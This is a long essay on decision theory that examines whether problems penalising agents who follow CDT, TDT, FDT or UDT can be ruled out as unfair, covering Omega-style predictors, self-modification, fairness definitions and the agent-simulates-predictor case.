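A commenter under Schwarz's post replies that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium whether or not we count indecision as an option, but objects that counting it would make the theory both require and forbid indecision. In its simplest form, Brouwer's theorem says that a *continuous* function that takes each number from 0 to 1 to a number in that range must take some number to itself. DP(CDT) isn't continuous, because the correct probability jumps from 1 to 0 as p rises past 1/2.

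Schwarz isn't sure what to say about problems with no equilibrium, but he lists four possible verdicts. They fare differently in DP(CDT):

- **A dilemma.** CDT forbids every act. Then it doesn't permit the opaque box, so that box holds $2,000. The agent can work this out, and the opaque box now looks better even on the supposition that the agent takes it. CDT would have to permit it after all.
- **Silence.** CDT neither permits nor forbids anything. The opaque box again holds $2,000, and again CDT has an obvious recommendation to make.
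- **Indeterminacy.** There is no fact about whether CDT permits the opaque box. Omega then can't follow the rule, because a real box has to be either full or empty.
- **A backup rule.** CDT has an extra rule for such cases, which picks an act. Omega can follow this rule as well, so the recipe works again.

The first two verdicts in DP(CDT) undermine themselves because a verdict about what CDT permits changes what is in the box. This differs from Death in Damascus, where declaring a dilemma doesn't move Death to another city.

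For an agent with accurate beliefs, then, CDT violates Skalse's assumption that a theory always permits some act. CDT doesn't determine what its followers do in such cases, so it would be wrong to say that they lose. But this doesn't help CDT's defenders much. A theory that gives no answer hasn't done as well as its rivals, and Schwarz himself wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, so those instructions should cover cases where no act is stable.

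Anyone who builds a CDT agent has to supply the missing answer. For example, the agent might start by supposing that the opaque box is full, reconsider a fixed number of times, and act on its last conclusion. Its conclusions alternate between "opaque" and "transparent":

| Number of conclusions before acting | What the agent takes | What is in the opaque box | The agent gets | The best rival gets |
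|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 11 | Opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |

Both agents lose in the problems built from them, and both act on false beliefs. The first thinks the opaque box is empty, and the second thinks it's full. A defender of CDT could blame these beliefs rather than the theory.

Changing Omega's rule can also give CDT an answer. Suppose Omega runs one CDT agent that settles ties with an unpredictable coin toss, and fills the opaque box only if that agent took the transparent one. Then p = 1/2 is consistent, because the agent is indifferent and tosses its coin, so the opaque box is full half the time. But each box is then worth $1,000 on average to anyone who takes it, so the change also removes the penalty for following CDT.

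The ten-box problem has a similar gap when Omega simulates a CDT agent instead of a TDT agent. If CDT agents believe the money is in box 1, they take box 1, so Omega puts the money in box 2. If they believe it's in box 2, they take box 2, so Omega puts the money in box 1. If they choose at random, all ten boxes tie and the money is in box 1, so they should stop choosing at random. In the comments, drnickbone considers several answers to what CDT would do, including that it would "just go into a loop or collapse in a heap". TDT has a stable answer, picking each box with 10% probability, because it compares possible outputs and treats the money's location as depending on the output.

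Problem 1 with a simulated CDT agent creates no cycle, because a CDT agent that is sure it isn't the simulation takes both boxes whatever it believes about box B. So CDT has no general difficulty with problem descriptions that mention it, and these failures depend on the particular pair of theory and problem.

### Predictions that can't come true

A predictor can also fail if it lets the agent see the prediction, because the agent might always do the opposite. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, such an agent takes both boxes if the large box is full and only the large box if it is empty. If a full box means "I predict that you will one-box" and an empty box means "I predict that you will two-box", the prediction is false either way, so no predictor, however intelligent, can be right about this agent.

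This objection came up in the discussion of Gary Drescher's post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). Drescher answered that his rules don't require the predictor to be right about the final act. The predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box, and fills the real box if the simulated agent takes only that one. The simulated contrary agent takes both, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. The real agent sees the empty box, takes only that one, and gets nothing. The predictor correctly forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, although the real agent never saw one.

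The predictor could just as well test the agent with an *empty* box, and the best behaviour is then different. The payoffs follow directly from the two rules:

| | Test with a full box | Test with an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

In the last column, the contrary agent passes the test by taking the empty box and then takes everything when it finds the real box full. An FDT agent that chooses a whole policy would do the same. So "the predictor fills the box if it expects one-boxing" is incomplete when the agent can see inside, because it doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees.

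Another repair is for the predictor to announce a prediction only when it will still come true once announced. The predictor simulates telling the agent "you will take both boxes", and says this to the real agent only if the simulated one then takes both. The contrary agent would never hear a prediction from this predictor.

A predictor that always shows the agent a correct forecast is impossible for some agents, so we can't use it to compare all procedures. The problems built from named procedures don't need such a predictor, because they rely on what a procedure returns when given a description that doesn't include the answer.

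### Which program did Omega simulate?

Problem 1 refers to "an agent running TDT", but Omega has to simulate a particular program rather than a theory, and another agent's program might differ from that one yet reason the same way. A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines "TDT-prime", a program that reasons just as TDT does but that Omega fails to recognize as a copy. The commenter says TDT-prime would take both boxes and win.

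Others reply that the outcome depends on whether TDT-prime has to treat the simulated choice as linked to its own, not on what Omega recognizes, since Omega never examines the real agent in Problem 1. If TDT-prime has to treat the choices as linked, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it can show that they are separate, it takes both and gets $1,001,000.

A difference in code isn't enough to make an agent choose differently from the simulated agent. One commenter imagines a TDT-prime that converts all dollar amounts to yen before deciding. It should still be able to prove that it will choose as the simulated agent does. Another version behaves differently only when a walrus is nearby. Problem 1 contains no walrus, so this version also makes the same choice as the simulation.

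*notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a person from the algorithm the person follows, and the predictor examined only the algorithm. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bet on the answer. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime on a different calculator, which checks 7 as one of the steps. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused your bet. In the same way, the real agent may be a longer calculation than the one the predictor ran, and the two are linked only through the part they share.

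### Alice and Bob

A commenter sharpens the problem with two TDT programs that can read their own source code. They are identical except for a code comment that names one Alice and the other Bob. (A code comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips.) In this version of Problem 1, Omega reveals that it simulated Alice.

Both programs could follow the rule "take one box if the simulated program's text is identical to mine, and take both otherwise". For the simulated Alice, the two texts match, so she takes one box and box B is full.

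| Real agent | Finds that the simulated program is | Takes | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Exactly the same | Box B | $1,000,000 |
| Bob | The same except for a comment | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| CDT agent | A different program | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

Bob can safely take both boxes because the simulated program compared Alice with Alice, while Bob compares himself with Alice. The two programs apply the same rule to different inputs, so they can return different acts. Alice can't safely take both boxes, because if she did, the simulated Alice would have done so too.

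The commenter compares this with a version of TDT that ignores comments, in which Alice and Bob both take one box and get $1,000,000. If the programs use the comments, Alice still gets $1,000,000 and Bob gets $1,000 more. An agent that cares only about money should therefore use the comments.

When Omega reveals the exact program, it penalizes only that program, not TDT as a whole. Suppose there are N variants of TDT that differ only in a comment, and Omega simulates one at random and names it. A real TDT agent has a 1/N chance of running the named variant, so it averages $1,001,000 − $1,000/N. That is $500 less than a CDT agent gets if there are two variants, and $1 less if there are a thousand.

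Omega can block this escape by saying only that it simulated some TDT agent. Bob then can't rule out that it simulated him, so he has to take one box. drnickbone points out that Omega might reveal how it chose the program but not which one it chose.

### Sneaky strategies in the ten-box problem

Variants of TDT can gain much more in Problem 2, where a TDT agent has only a 10% chance of finding the million. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone's follow-up post, covers strategies like these. One commenter suggests adding a random bit to each TDT agent's code in advance, so that agents with one value (TDT-A) always take box 1 and agents with the other (TDT-B) always take box 2.

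If Omega simulates a TDT-A agent, the other nine boxes tie at zero and the money goes in box 2. If it simulates a TDT-B agent, the money goes in box 1. Each agent therefore wins exactly when Omega simulated the other kind. How well this works depends on details that the original problem leaves open:

| What Omega simulates | Where the money is | TDT agent's chance | CDT agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
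| One kind, chosen by a coin toss and kept secret | Box 1 or box 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Both kinds, in equal numbers | Box 3 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the penalty disappears. TDT agents win five times as often as before, and CDT agents have to guess. In the second row, the strategy backfires because Omega finds that TDT agents never take box 3. If Omega instead reveals the exact code it simulated, an agent with that code can't do better than choosing at random, so its chance of winning returns to 10%.

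drnickbone also considers a "logical coin". The agent tries to compute a digit of pi so far along that only Omega has the resources to finish, and takes box 1 if the digit is even and box 2 if it's odd. The real agent runs out of time and guesses between the two boxes. Since the simulated agent finishes and always takes the same box, the money is in box 1 or box 2, and the real agent has a 50% chance. drnickbone thinks this looks like cheating. It also works only if Omega gives the simulated agent more time than the real one. With equal time, both agents guess between boxes 1 and 2, and the money is in box 3.

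### The price of telling yourself apart

Agents who look for differences between themselves and their near copies may do worse in other problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two TDT agents cooperate because each knows the other's choice matches its own. drnickbone worries that if the variants can prove their choices are separate, they will stop cooperating with each other and become "CliqueBots", programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. With 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, Alice and Bob would each lose a point because of a comment in the code. A population of CliqueBots would divide into groups that defect against each other. Giving each program a list of acceptable partners would help only with partners somebody had thought of in advance.

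The commenter who invented Alice and Bob argues that they can avoid this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each faces a program identical to their own except for a comment. They apply the same rule to matching inputs, so they make the same choice and both cooperate. In Problem 1, Bob examines a program that was examining an exact copy of itself, so the inputs don't match. Another commenter objects that Bob can't treat Alice as the same in one problem and as different in the other, but eventually accepts the argument. Bob should ask whether Alice's choice in her situation has to match his choice in his, rather than whether they are the same program.

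This seems right for Alice and Bob, whose difference is easy to see and plainly irrelevant. It's much harder to tell whether differences matter when they are spread through thousands of lines of code. In practice, people have used cruder methods. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a particular string of text, which stood for a promise to cooperate. Filan doubts this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

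Even if Bob loses nothing here, Omega can still penalize him by simulating him and revealing his code. Alice then takes both boxes, while Bob has to settle for one. drnickbone observes that every variant has a problem of this kind, in which it does worse than CDT and every other variant.

### What a predictor can find out from a program

The predictor in Discrimination has a harder task than the one in Problem 1 because it has to tell whether the real agent runs TDT. If it looks for one exact piece of source code, Bob can avoid detection by adding a comment. To catch every disguised version, it would have to recognize any program that always gives the same answers as TDT.

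No computer program can do this for all possible agents. The reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. In plain words, no program can examine every other program and always tell correctly whether its behaviour has some given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For "always answers as TDT does", the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a perfect TDT detector exists.
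2. Take any program M, and write a new program that first runs M and then, if M ever finishes, answers as TDT does.
3. The new program answers as TDT does if M finishes, and never answers at all if M runs forever.
4. The detector could therefore tell us whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every M, so the detector can't exist.

The theorem implies that no predictor can have a method that decides, for every program, whether it is a version of TDT. A predictor can still compare two texts letter by letter, or run a program on one description and read off the answer if the program finishes in time. It can also recognize many particular programs as versions of TDT, for instance when somebody supplies a proof.

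A computer can't carry out Discrimination exactly as drnickbone describes it, paying the million to everyone except TDT agents, but it can still penalize all TDT agents. Omega could pay the million only to agents whose code exactly matches a short program that always takes both boxes. No version of TDT matches, however well disguised, and at least one rival gets the million. Omega would also deny the million to many agents unrelated to TDT, but penalizing a procedure doesn't require paying everyone else.

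A commenter argues that an agent might defeat prediction by making its code unintelligible, or by relying on a vast array of numbers that nobody can interpret. This would make it harder to tell which theory the agent follows, but Omega could still find out what the agent does in a given problem by running the code, even without understanding it.

Problem 1 and Skalse's recipe avoid these limits altogether. Omega chooses which procedure to run and never has to identify the real agent's.

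### Changing procedure before the predictor looks

An agent that expects a hostile predictor could rewrite itself in advance. In Discrimination, a TDT agent that becomes a CDT agent the night before gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. Similarly, a CDT agent that expects Newcomb's problem can get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 by making itself a one-boxer before the prediction. CDT recommends this because the change will *cause* the predictor to fill the box.

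If the predictor scanned a CDT agent last week, the agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself tonight, because nothing it does now can affect the scan. As a commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* says, a CDT agent would therefore turn itself into something that resembles a TDT agent but keeps the beliefs it had at the time of the change.

drnickbone asks whether a TDT agent who expects Problem 1 would want to become a CDT agent. This would be embarrassing, since TDT's supporters advertise it as a theory whose followers don't need to rewrite themselves. One commenter answers that the simulated agent would make the same change and take both boxes, which would leave the real agent with only $1,000. But this assumes that Omega's simulation includes the night before. Omega might instead start the simulation in the room, with a TDT agent who remembers having left itself unchanged.

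| | Simulation includes the night before | Simulation starts in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent remains a TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent becomes a CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the second column, TDT recommends its own replacement to gain $1,000. The simulated agent never chooses whether to rewrite, so that choice isn't linked to the contents of box B.

The same thing can happen in DP(FDT), where an FDT agent takes $1,000 and leaves $2,000 in the opaque box. If the agent rewrites itself the night before to take the opaque box, it gets the $2,000, because the contents depend on what FDT permits in DP(FDT) and not on what this agent has become. But Omega can set a new problem that starts the night before, in which the opaque box is empty if an FDT agent *with the chance to rewrite itself* would end up taking it. Rewriting then no longer helps, and the FDT agent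 does best by ending up with the $1,000, while a rival takes the $2,000.

A theory isn't necessarily refuted if it implies that its followers should abandon it, though some people think it is. Omega can run Discrimination against any theory, and any sensible theory would then imply that its followers should switch if they could. Likewise, if the law required believers in FDT to be tortured, it would be wise to stop believing in FDT even if it's true.

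A more specific complaint against CDT concerns Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds only to what agents will choose, not to which decision theory they follow. Under CDT, an agent should arrange in advance to take one box but, if it hasn't, should take both. A TDT agent needs no such arrangement because it will take one box anyway. Schwarz describes a related problem for what he calls an attractive form of CDT. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent may also let a coin decide, this theory permits the agent to choose a plan that it couldn't rationally carry out at every step.

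Defenders of CDT can reply that the agent's situation has changed, because once the prediction is made, its choice can no longer affect what goes in the box. The two sides in Newcomb's problem already disagree about whether this is a good reason to change course, so the complaint will mostly persuade people who would take one box.

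## Can the surviving cases be ruled out as unfair?

Several penalties survive once someone fills in the details. TDT agents get less than CDT agents in drnickbone's Problem 1 and in the ten-box problem, and FDT agents get less in DP(FDT), the problem that Skalse's recipe builds from FDT. FDT's defenders can still say that these problems are unfair, but they then need a definition of fairness that excludes these problems and keeps Newcomb's problem, because their case for FDT relies on what FDT agents win there. Such a definition can't be based only on what agents do. It can be based on what agents believe, but only if it favours the kind of belief that one-boxers consult over the kind that CDT agents consult.

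### Four definitions of a fair problem

- *No payment by procedure.* The payoff must not depend on which procedure the agent runs, except through the choices that the procedure leads to.
- *Extensionality.* Any two agents who take the same act must get the same outcome. This is Benja Fallenstein's condition.
- *Behaviour in the dilemma at hand.* The agent's beliefs must be accurate, and the outcome must depend only on how the agent behaves in this very dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this informally as their meaning of "fair".
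- *Same evidence.* The agents we compare must have the same beliefs when they choose. Skalse considers this condition without endorsing it.

The table applies each definition to the main constructions. The last column assumes that the agents know which theory they follow and can work out what it recommends.

| Problem | No payment by procedure | Extensionality | Behaviour in the dilemma at hand | Same evidence |
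|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, which pays by procedure | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Newcomb's Revenge, which pays for two-boxing elsewhere | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Problem 1 | Fair | Fair | Fair as worded | Unfair |
| DP(FDT) | Fair | Fair | Fair as worded | Unfair |
| Newcomb's problem | Fair | Fair | Fair, but CDT's defenders disagree | Unfair |

Discrimination fails every test because it pays TDT and CDT agents different amounts for the same act. Newcomb's Revenge isn't extensional either, and Yudkowsky and Soares exclude it because the money depends on a choice in some other dilemma. They also apply this rule when it favors CDT. CDT agents would do badly in an imagined game that punishes people for taking $100 in a different problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count this against CDT.

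Newcomb's problem is extensional only if "the same outcome" means the same chances, because when the predictor is right 99% of the time, two people can both take one box and get different amounts by luck. It must also omit a footnote in Nozick's original version, which has the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. With that clause, someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads would get nothing, while someone who takes it deliberately gets the million. Later writers usually drop the clause.

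Extensionality is also a claim about what *would* happen, so the record of past players can't establish it. Suppose everyone who ever took a certain vaccine was ill for a month, but they all happened to share a gene, and anyone without it would have been ill for a day. The same act has led to the same outcome every time, but the problem isn't extensional because the outcome also depends on the gene.

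Problem 1 and DP(FDT) satisfy the first three definitions as worded. The FDT agent in DP(FDT) has accurate beliefs, and anyone who takes the same box gets the same amount. The contents depend on what FDT permits, but for a CDT agent this is a background fact, like the $1,000 in the transparent box.

Tightening these definitions further wouldn't help, because they limit only which facts about the player can affect the payoff, and what FDT permits isn't a fact about the player. One stricter standard, from the literature on TDT, is that a problem be "action-determined", meaning that its rules mention nothing about the agent except acts the agent has actually performed. A "decision-determined" problem may also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box before anyone acts. Supporters of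 TDT concede that no agent can do better than a CDT agent in action-determined problems, so a defender of CDT might want to count only those problems as fair.

But DP(CDT), the problem that the recipe builds from CDT, is action-determined under the same definition, and CDT gives no stable answer in it. The claim that CDT can't be beaten assumes that a CDT agent knows the outcome of each act and picks the best. No agent following CDT can do that in DP(CDT). So even a definition made to suit CDT includes a problem on which CDT fails.

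### What does the outcome have to depend on?

Schwarz made a different complaint in his referee report. He asked what "depends" means in the phrase "depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand". The word has at least three possible meanings, and in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem the phrase can be true on one meaning and false on another.

| What "depends on the act" means | Is the million in the box dependent on the act? | Is cancer dependent on smoking? | Theory this favours |
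|---|---|---|---|
| The act is evidence about it | Yes | Yes | EDT |
| The act causes it | No | No | CDT |
| It varies with the output of the agent's procedure | Yes | No | FDT |

If dependence is a matter of evidence, Schwarz says, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's defenders will say that evidential dependence is the right standard. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, people who refrain from smoking are healthier on average because fewer of them have the lesion. FDT's defenders will answer that refraining didn't make anyone healthier. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the plain comparison of how well people end up.

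Defenders of CDT agree that evidence isn't enough. They add that Newcomb's problem isn't fair on Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and also on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents get more in the long run in many, but not all, fair problems. He calls it "a very special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT".

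"The dilemma at hand" is no clearer. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the payoff depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if it in fact sees an empty one. The draft that Schwarz refereed allowed for this by referring to the agent's "actual and counterfactual" behaviour. But in Newcomb's Revenge, the payoff also depends on what the agent would do on hearing a different description. If the agent might hear either description, the two could be called observations within a single larger dilemma, and the definition doesn't determine where one dilemma ends and another begins.

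### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Long before anyone proposed FDT, causal decision theorists had an answer to the objection that one-boxers get richer. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis defended two-boxers on similar grounds in 1981. On this view, CDT agents can't help being CDT agents, and for any theory, one can construct problems in which its followers are bound to do badly.

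James Joyce developed the answer in 1999 with two characters, Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who leaves it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel says the predictor knew she was the type who takes the money, so the million was never there for her and $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were Irene's type, because she would like to have had Irene's options, but she still thinks that Irene, given those options, threw away $1,000.

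This isn't just an excuse made up after losing, because the same reasoning applies in the smoking problem. There, people without the lesion do better than people with it and are more likely to refrain from smoking, but most philosophers don't conclude that refraining is wise. Rachel thinks one-boxers are in the same position as people born without the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone can get the million. You only have to "predictably take one box", whatever your reason. They think you could reasonably complain that you had no say in which procedure you run, but not that you had no say in what you do.

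They also describe a test that separates the predictor from the lesion. Offer a CDT agent two binding commitments:

1. Before the prediction, it can bind itself to take one box.
2. Before the cancer spreads, it can bind itself not to smoke.

A CDT agent would accept the commitment to one-box but reject the commitment not to smoke, which would deprive it of a pleasure without changing its risk of cancer. So the problems differ in a way that matters to CDT's own followers.

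Rachel can accept all of this, because her choice comes after the prediction. The word "predictably" also matters, because she can't now *cause* herself to have been predictable. She is free to take one box, but if the predictor expected her to take two, she will find it empty and leave with nothing. A functional decision theorist will say that Rachel's choice and the prediction are two results of the same calculation, so she shouldn't imagine changing one without the other. That may be right, but it is FDT's account of choice rather than a neutral standard of fairness.

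Bentham's Bulldog objects that each theory wins only by its own standard, and also points out that defenders of CDT have always distinguished between having a beneficial disposition and acting rationally. They agree that being a one-boxer is beneficial. Anyone who rejects the distinction needs an argument against it. The fact that one-boxers end up with more money isn't such an argument, because both sides expected that result.

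Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally that there is no agreed measure of which decision theory does better, even within a single problem. He suspects that settling on a measure is about as hard as settling on a theory, because each plausible measure corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which theory is better.

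The lack of a neutral test for fairness doesn't show that there is no answer about which problems are fair. People can still argue about the answer by, for example, comparing how simple their theories are or what they recommend in other cases. But FDT's defenders can't use a theory-laden judgement of fairness to dismiss DP(FDT) and then present FDT's record in the remaining problems as independent support. The difficulty is especially clear in the early literature on TDT, which called a problem fair when doing worse than others in it reflects badly on the agent's rationality. To apply that definition, you must already know what a rational agent would do.

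### When do two agents face the same problem?

Skalse suggests a way out that doesn't use the word "fair". Perhaps the FDT agent and the CDT agent in DP(FDT) are not facing the same problem, in which case their results don't show that one theory did better than the other in it. He distinguishes three senses in which two agents might be in the same situation:

- They are *physically equivalent* if their environments work in the same way, with the same possible states, the same acts, the same consequences for each act and the same value for each outcome.
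- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents make identical observations before they choose.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

These kinds of equivalence usually go together. People in identical rooms see the same things and can draw the same conclusions from them. In DP(FDT), the FDT and CDT agents face the same two boxes and hear the same announcement, so their situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if each agent knows which theory it follows, they are not epistemically equivalent. The FDT agent can reason that if it takes the opaque box, then FDT permits taking it, so the box is empty. The CDT agent can't infer this from its own choice. If epistemic equivalence is the kind that matters, DP(FDT) doesn't show one theory doing better than another in the same problem.

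But this may exclude Newcomb's problem too. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent each know which theory they follow. The EDT agent can predict that it will take one box and infer that the opaque box is probably full, while the CDT agent can predict that it will take both and infer that the opaque box is probably empty. They have different beliefs, so they aren't in the same problem either, and the EDT agent's extra money is no longer evidence against CDT.

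Skalse notes that if the agents can't predict their own choices, they could be in the same problem after all. This has the strange consequence that a comparison can become unfair while the agents are thinking. Suppose both agents have just heard the rules of Newcomb's problem and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the box is full. The comparison is fair at this point. Five minutes later, the boxes are unchanged, but the comparison is unfair because each agent has worked out what it is going to do.

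Taken literally, the condition is even stricter. A CDT agent that knows which theory it follows believes "I follow CDT", and an FDT agent doesn't, so the two would not be epistemically equivalent even when choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. To be useful, the condition has to cover only beliefs relevant to the choice.

Skalse doesn't say which beliefs those are, and there are two obvious candidates. We could require the agents to agree about what is in the opaque box *given each act they might take*. Or we could require them to agree about what is in the box *outright*. These give opposite results:

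| | Beliefs about the box given each act | Beliefs about the box outright |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Same for both agents: probably full given one-boxing, probably empty given two-boxing | Different: one-boxers expect it to be full, two-boxers expect it to be empty |
| DP(FDT) | Different: given "opaque", the FDT agent expects an empty box and the CDT agent a full one | Same: both know that it holds $2,000 |

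A defender of FDT can require the same beliefs given each act, which keeps Newcomb's problem and excludes DP(FDT), as FDT's defenders wanted. But a defender of CDT can require the same outright beliefs, which keeps DP(FDT) and excludes Newcomb's problem. Each side has a principled reason for its choice, because it defines "the same problem" by the kind of belief its own theory uses to evaluate acts. But each definition excludes the problem in which that side's agents end up poorer.

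### Comparing Fiona's result with Carl's

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares point out the difficulty with problems built from a named procedure. They call their FDT agent Fiona and their CDT agent Carl. If you punish anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, Fiona always loses, while Carl might win.

They find the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They say we should compare her result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl", rather than with his result in her game. Carl always loses his version too, so the two tie.

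The simplest way to generalize this is to replace the named procedure in any problem with the procedure of whoever is playing. We can try this on the surviving constructions, substituting FDT for TDT in those that drnickbone designed. We can also use a problem based on the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT. An agent plays against a psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that one gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Fiona and her twin both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while Carl and his twin both defect and get $1,000 each.

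In the original game, everyone plays against their *own* twin. Suppose instead that everyone plays against a recording of the move FDT returns for this game. Fiona still cooperates, since her move and the recorded one are the same output of FDT. Carl can work out that the recorded move is "cooperate", so he defects and gets $1,001,000.

| Problem | Fiona, named version | Carl, named version | Fiona, after the swap | Carl, after the swap |
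|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against FDT's move | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten boxes | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 | $100,000 on average | No stable choice |
| DP(FDT) | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | No stable choice |

Fiona is behind in every row before the swap and in none after it. In Problem 1, the swap produces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who simulates the player.

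This result depends on the swap, which FDT's defenders can't justify without already accepting FDT. The swap makes the contents of the boxes vary with the player's own output, which is how FDT tells its followers to compare their options. A causal decision theorist would rather let Fiona and Carl choose from boxes with the same contents, as the named versions do.

The swap isn't a general method either. Yudkowsky and Soares say it's unclear what principled, general method would turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into one that is unfair to another, and they aren't sure that a counterpart always exists. One obstacle is that CDT doesn't give a stable recommendation in the last two rows, so there is no result to compare with Fiona's.

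It can also be hard to find what to swap. The rule "act differently from Fiona" mentions her by name, but a rule might instead refer to the output of a ten-thousand-line program that never mentions FDT and always agrees with it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell whether a program agrees with FDT. If we instead swapped every program that agrees with Fiona on this one occasion, we would also replace unrelated programs that match her by coincidence, such as those in pocket calculators and thermostats.

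Later writers have mostly tried to define a class of fair problems directly. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a discussion that Chris_Leong started on LessWrong, one contributor reports defining three such classes for UDT and calls them "all basically equivalent". One consists of single-player games, another of programs that can consult an oracle about which programs halt, and the third of formulas in provability logic. The contributor hasn't managed to define a fair class for programs without an oracle.

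These classes make the discussion more exact, but they don't provide the missing translation. Fallenstein's evil problems are written in provability logic, and UDT fails on them unless it has stronger axioms. So a class of problems can have a precise definition and still contain a problem built from the procedure the class was meant to suit.

### A case without a hostile predictor

The surviving problems can't all be ruled out as unfair attempts to make FDT look bad. In Schwarz's *Procreation*, nobody is trying to make an FDT agent do badly. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is certain that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

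If the man follows FDT, he considers what would have happened if FDT recommended against having children. His father would probably have followed that advice, and the man wouldn't exist. So he has the child and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same kind of father reasons that nothing he does now can change the fact that he exists, so he stays childless and has a much better life.

This case has the same structure as Problem 1. The father's decision corresponds to the simulation, existing to the million in box B, and a childless life to the extra $1,000. It also passes the same fairness tests, because the man's beliefs are accurate and anyone in his position who has a child will be miserable, whatever theory he follows.

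A commenter under Schwarz's post objects that the story leads to a regress. The father must have had the same reason to have a child, so the grandfather faced the choice too, and so on back. If somebody at the start of the line had no such reason, he would have stayed childless and the family would never have existed. But the commenter assumes that each son's choice is certain to match his father's. Schwarz answers that he meant a case where the match is only likely, so an FDT agent can be in it without contradiction.

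A defender of FDT could compare outcomes starting from before the father's choice, as one does in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Families who follow FDT are then more likely to have descendants. But the man in the example only needs his father to have followed FDT. If he follows CDT himself, he still exists and also has the pleasant life.

The translation from the footnote would change this result by giving Carl a father who followed CDT. That father would have stayed childless, so Carl would probably never have been born, while Fiona would be miserable but alive. It is hard to say whether this is the fairer comparison. Replacing the simulated agent in Problem 1 seems like a minor change to an artificial set-up, but in *Procreation* we would be replacing Carl's father, who is as much a part of Carl's circumstances as the town he grew up in.

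### Is it fair to punish foresight?

So far the predictor has been at least as good at calculating as the agent. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent is better at calculating, and the problem is hard to classify as fair or unfair under any definition. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a 2011 post about it by cousin_it, and a contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* credits the idea to Gary Drescher.

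The boxes and amounts are those of Newcomb's problem. The predictor isn't powerful enough to run the agent, so it relies on general reasoning about how the agent makes decisions. The agent follows UDT and *is* powerful enough to run the predictor. Things then go badly for the agent:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. Since it now knows this, it treats the contents as settled, like the answer to a sum it has finished. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so it takes both.
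3. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow the argument in the first two steps. It expects two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent's simulation was correct, and the agent gets $1,000. A UDT agent with a slower computer would have done better, because it couldn't have found out what was in the box and would still have treated the prediction as depending on its output. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when it can establish that the agent will take one box:

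| Agent | Takes | Can the predictor establish that it will one-box? | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program that always one-boxes | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| UDT agent too weak to simulate the predictor | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| UDT agent that simulates the predictor | Both boxes | No | $1,000 |
| Agent whose very long calculation ends in one-boxing | One box | No | $0 |

The last row shows that the problem isn't extensional. Three of these agents take one box, but one of the three gets nothing because its reasoning was too long for the predictor to follow. Leong raises the same concern in asking whether the problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor responds only to the decision, not to how the agent reached it. Here the length and complexity of the agent's procedure also matter.

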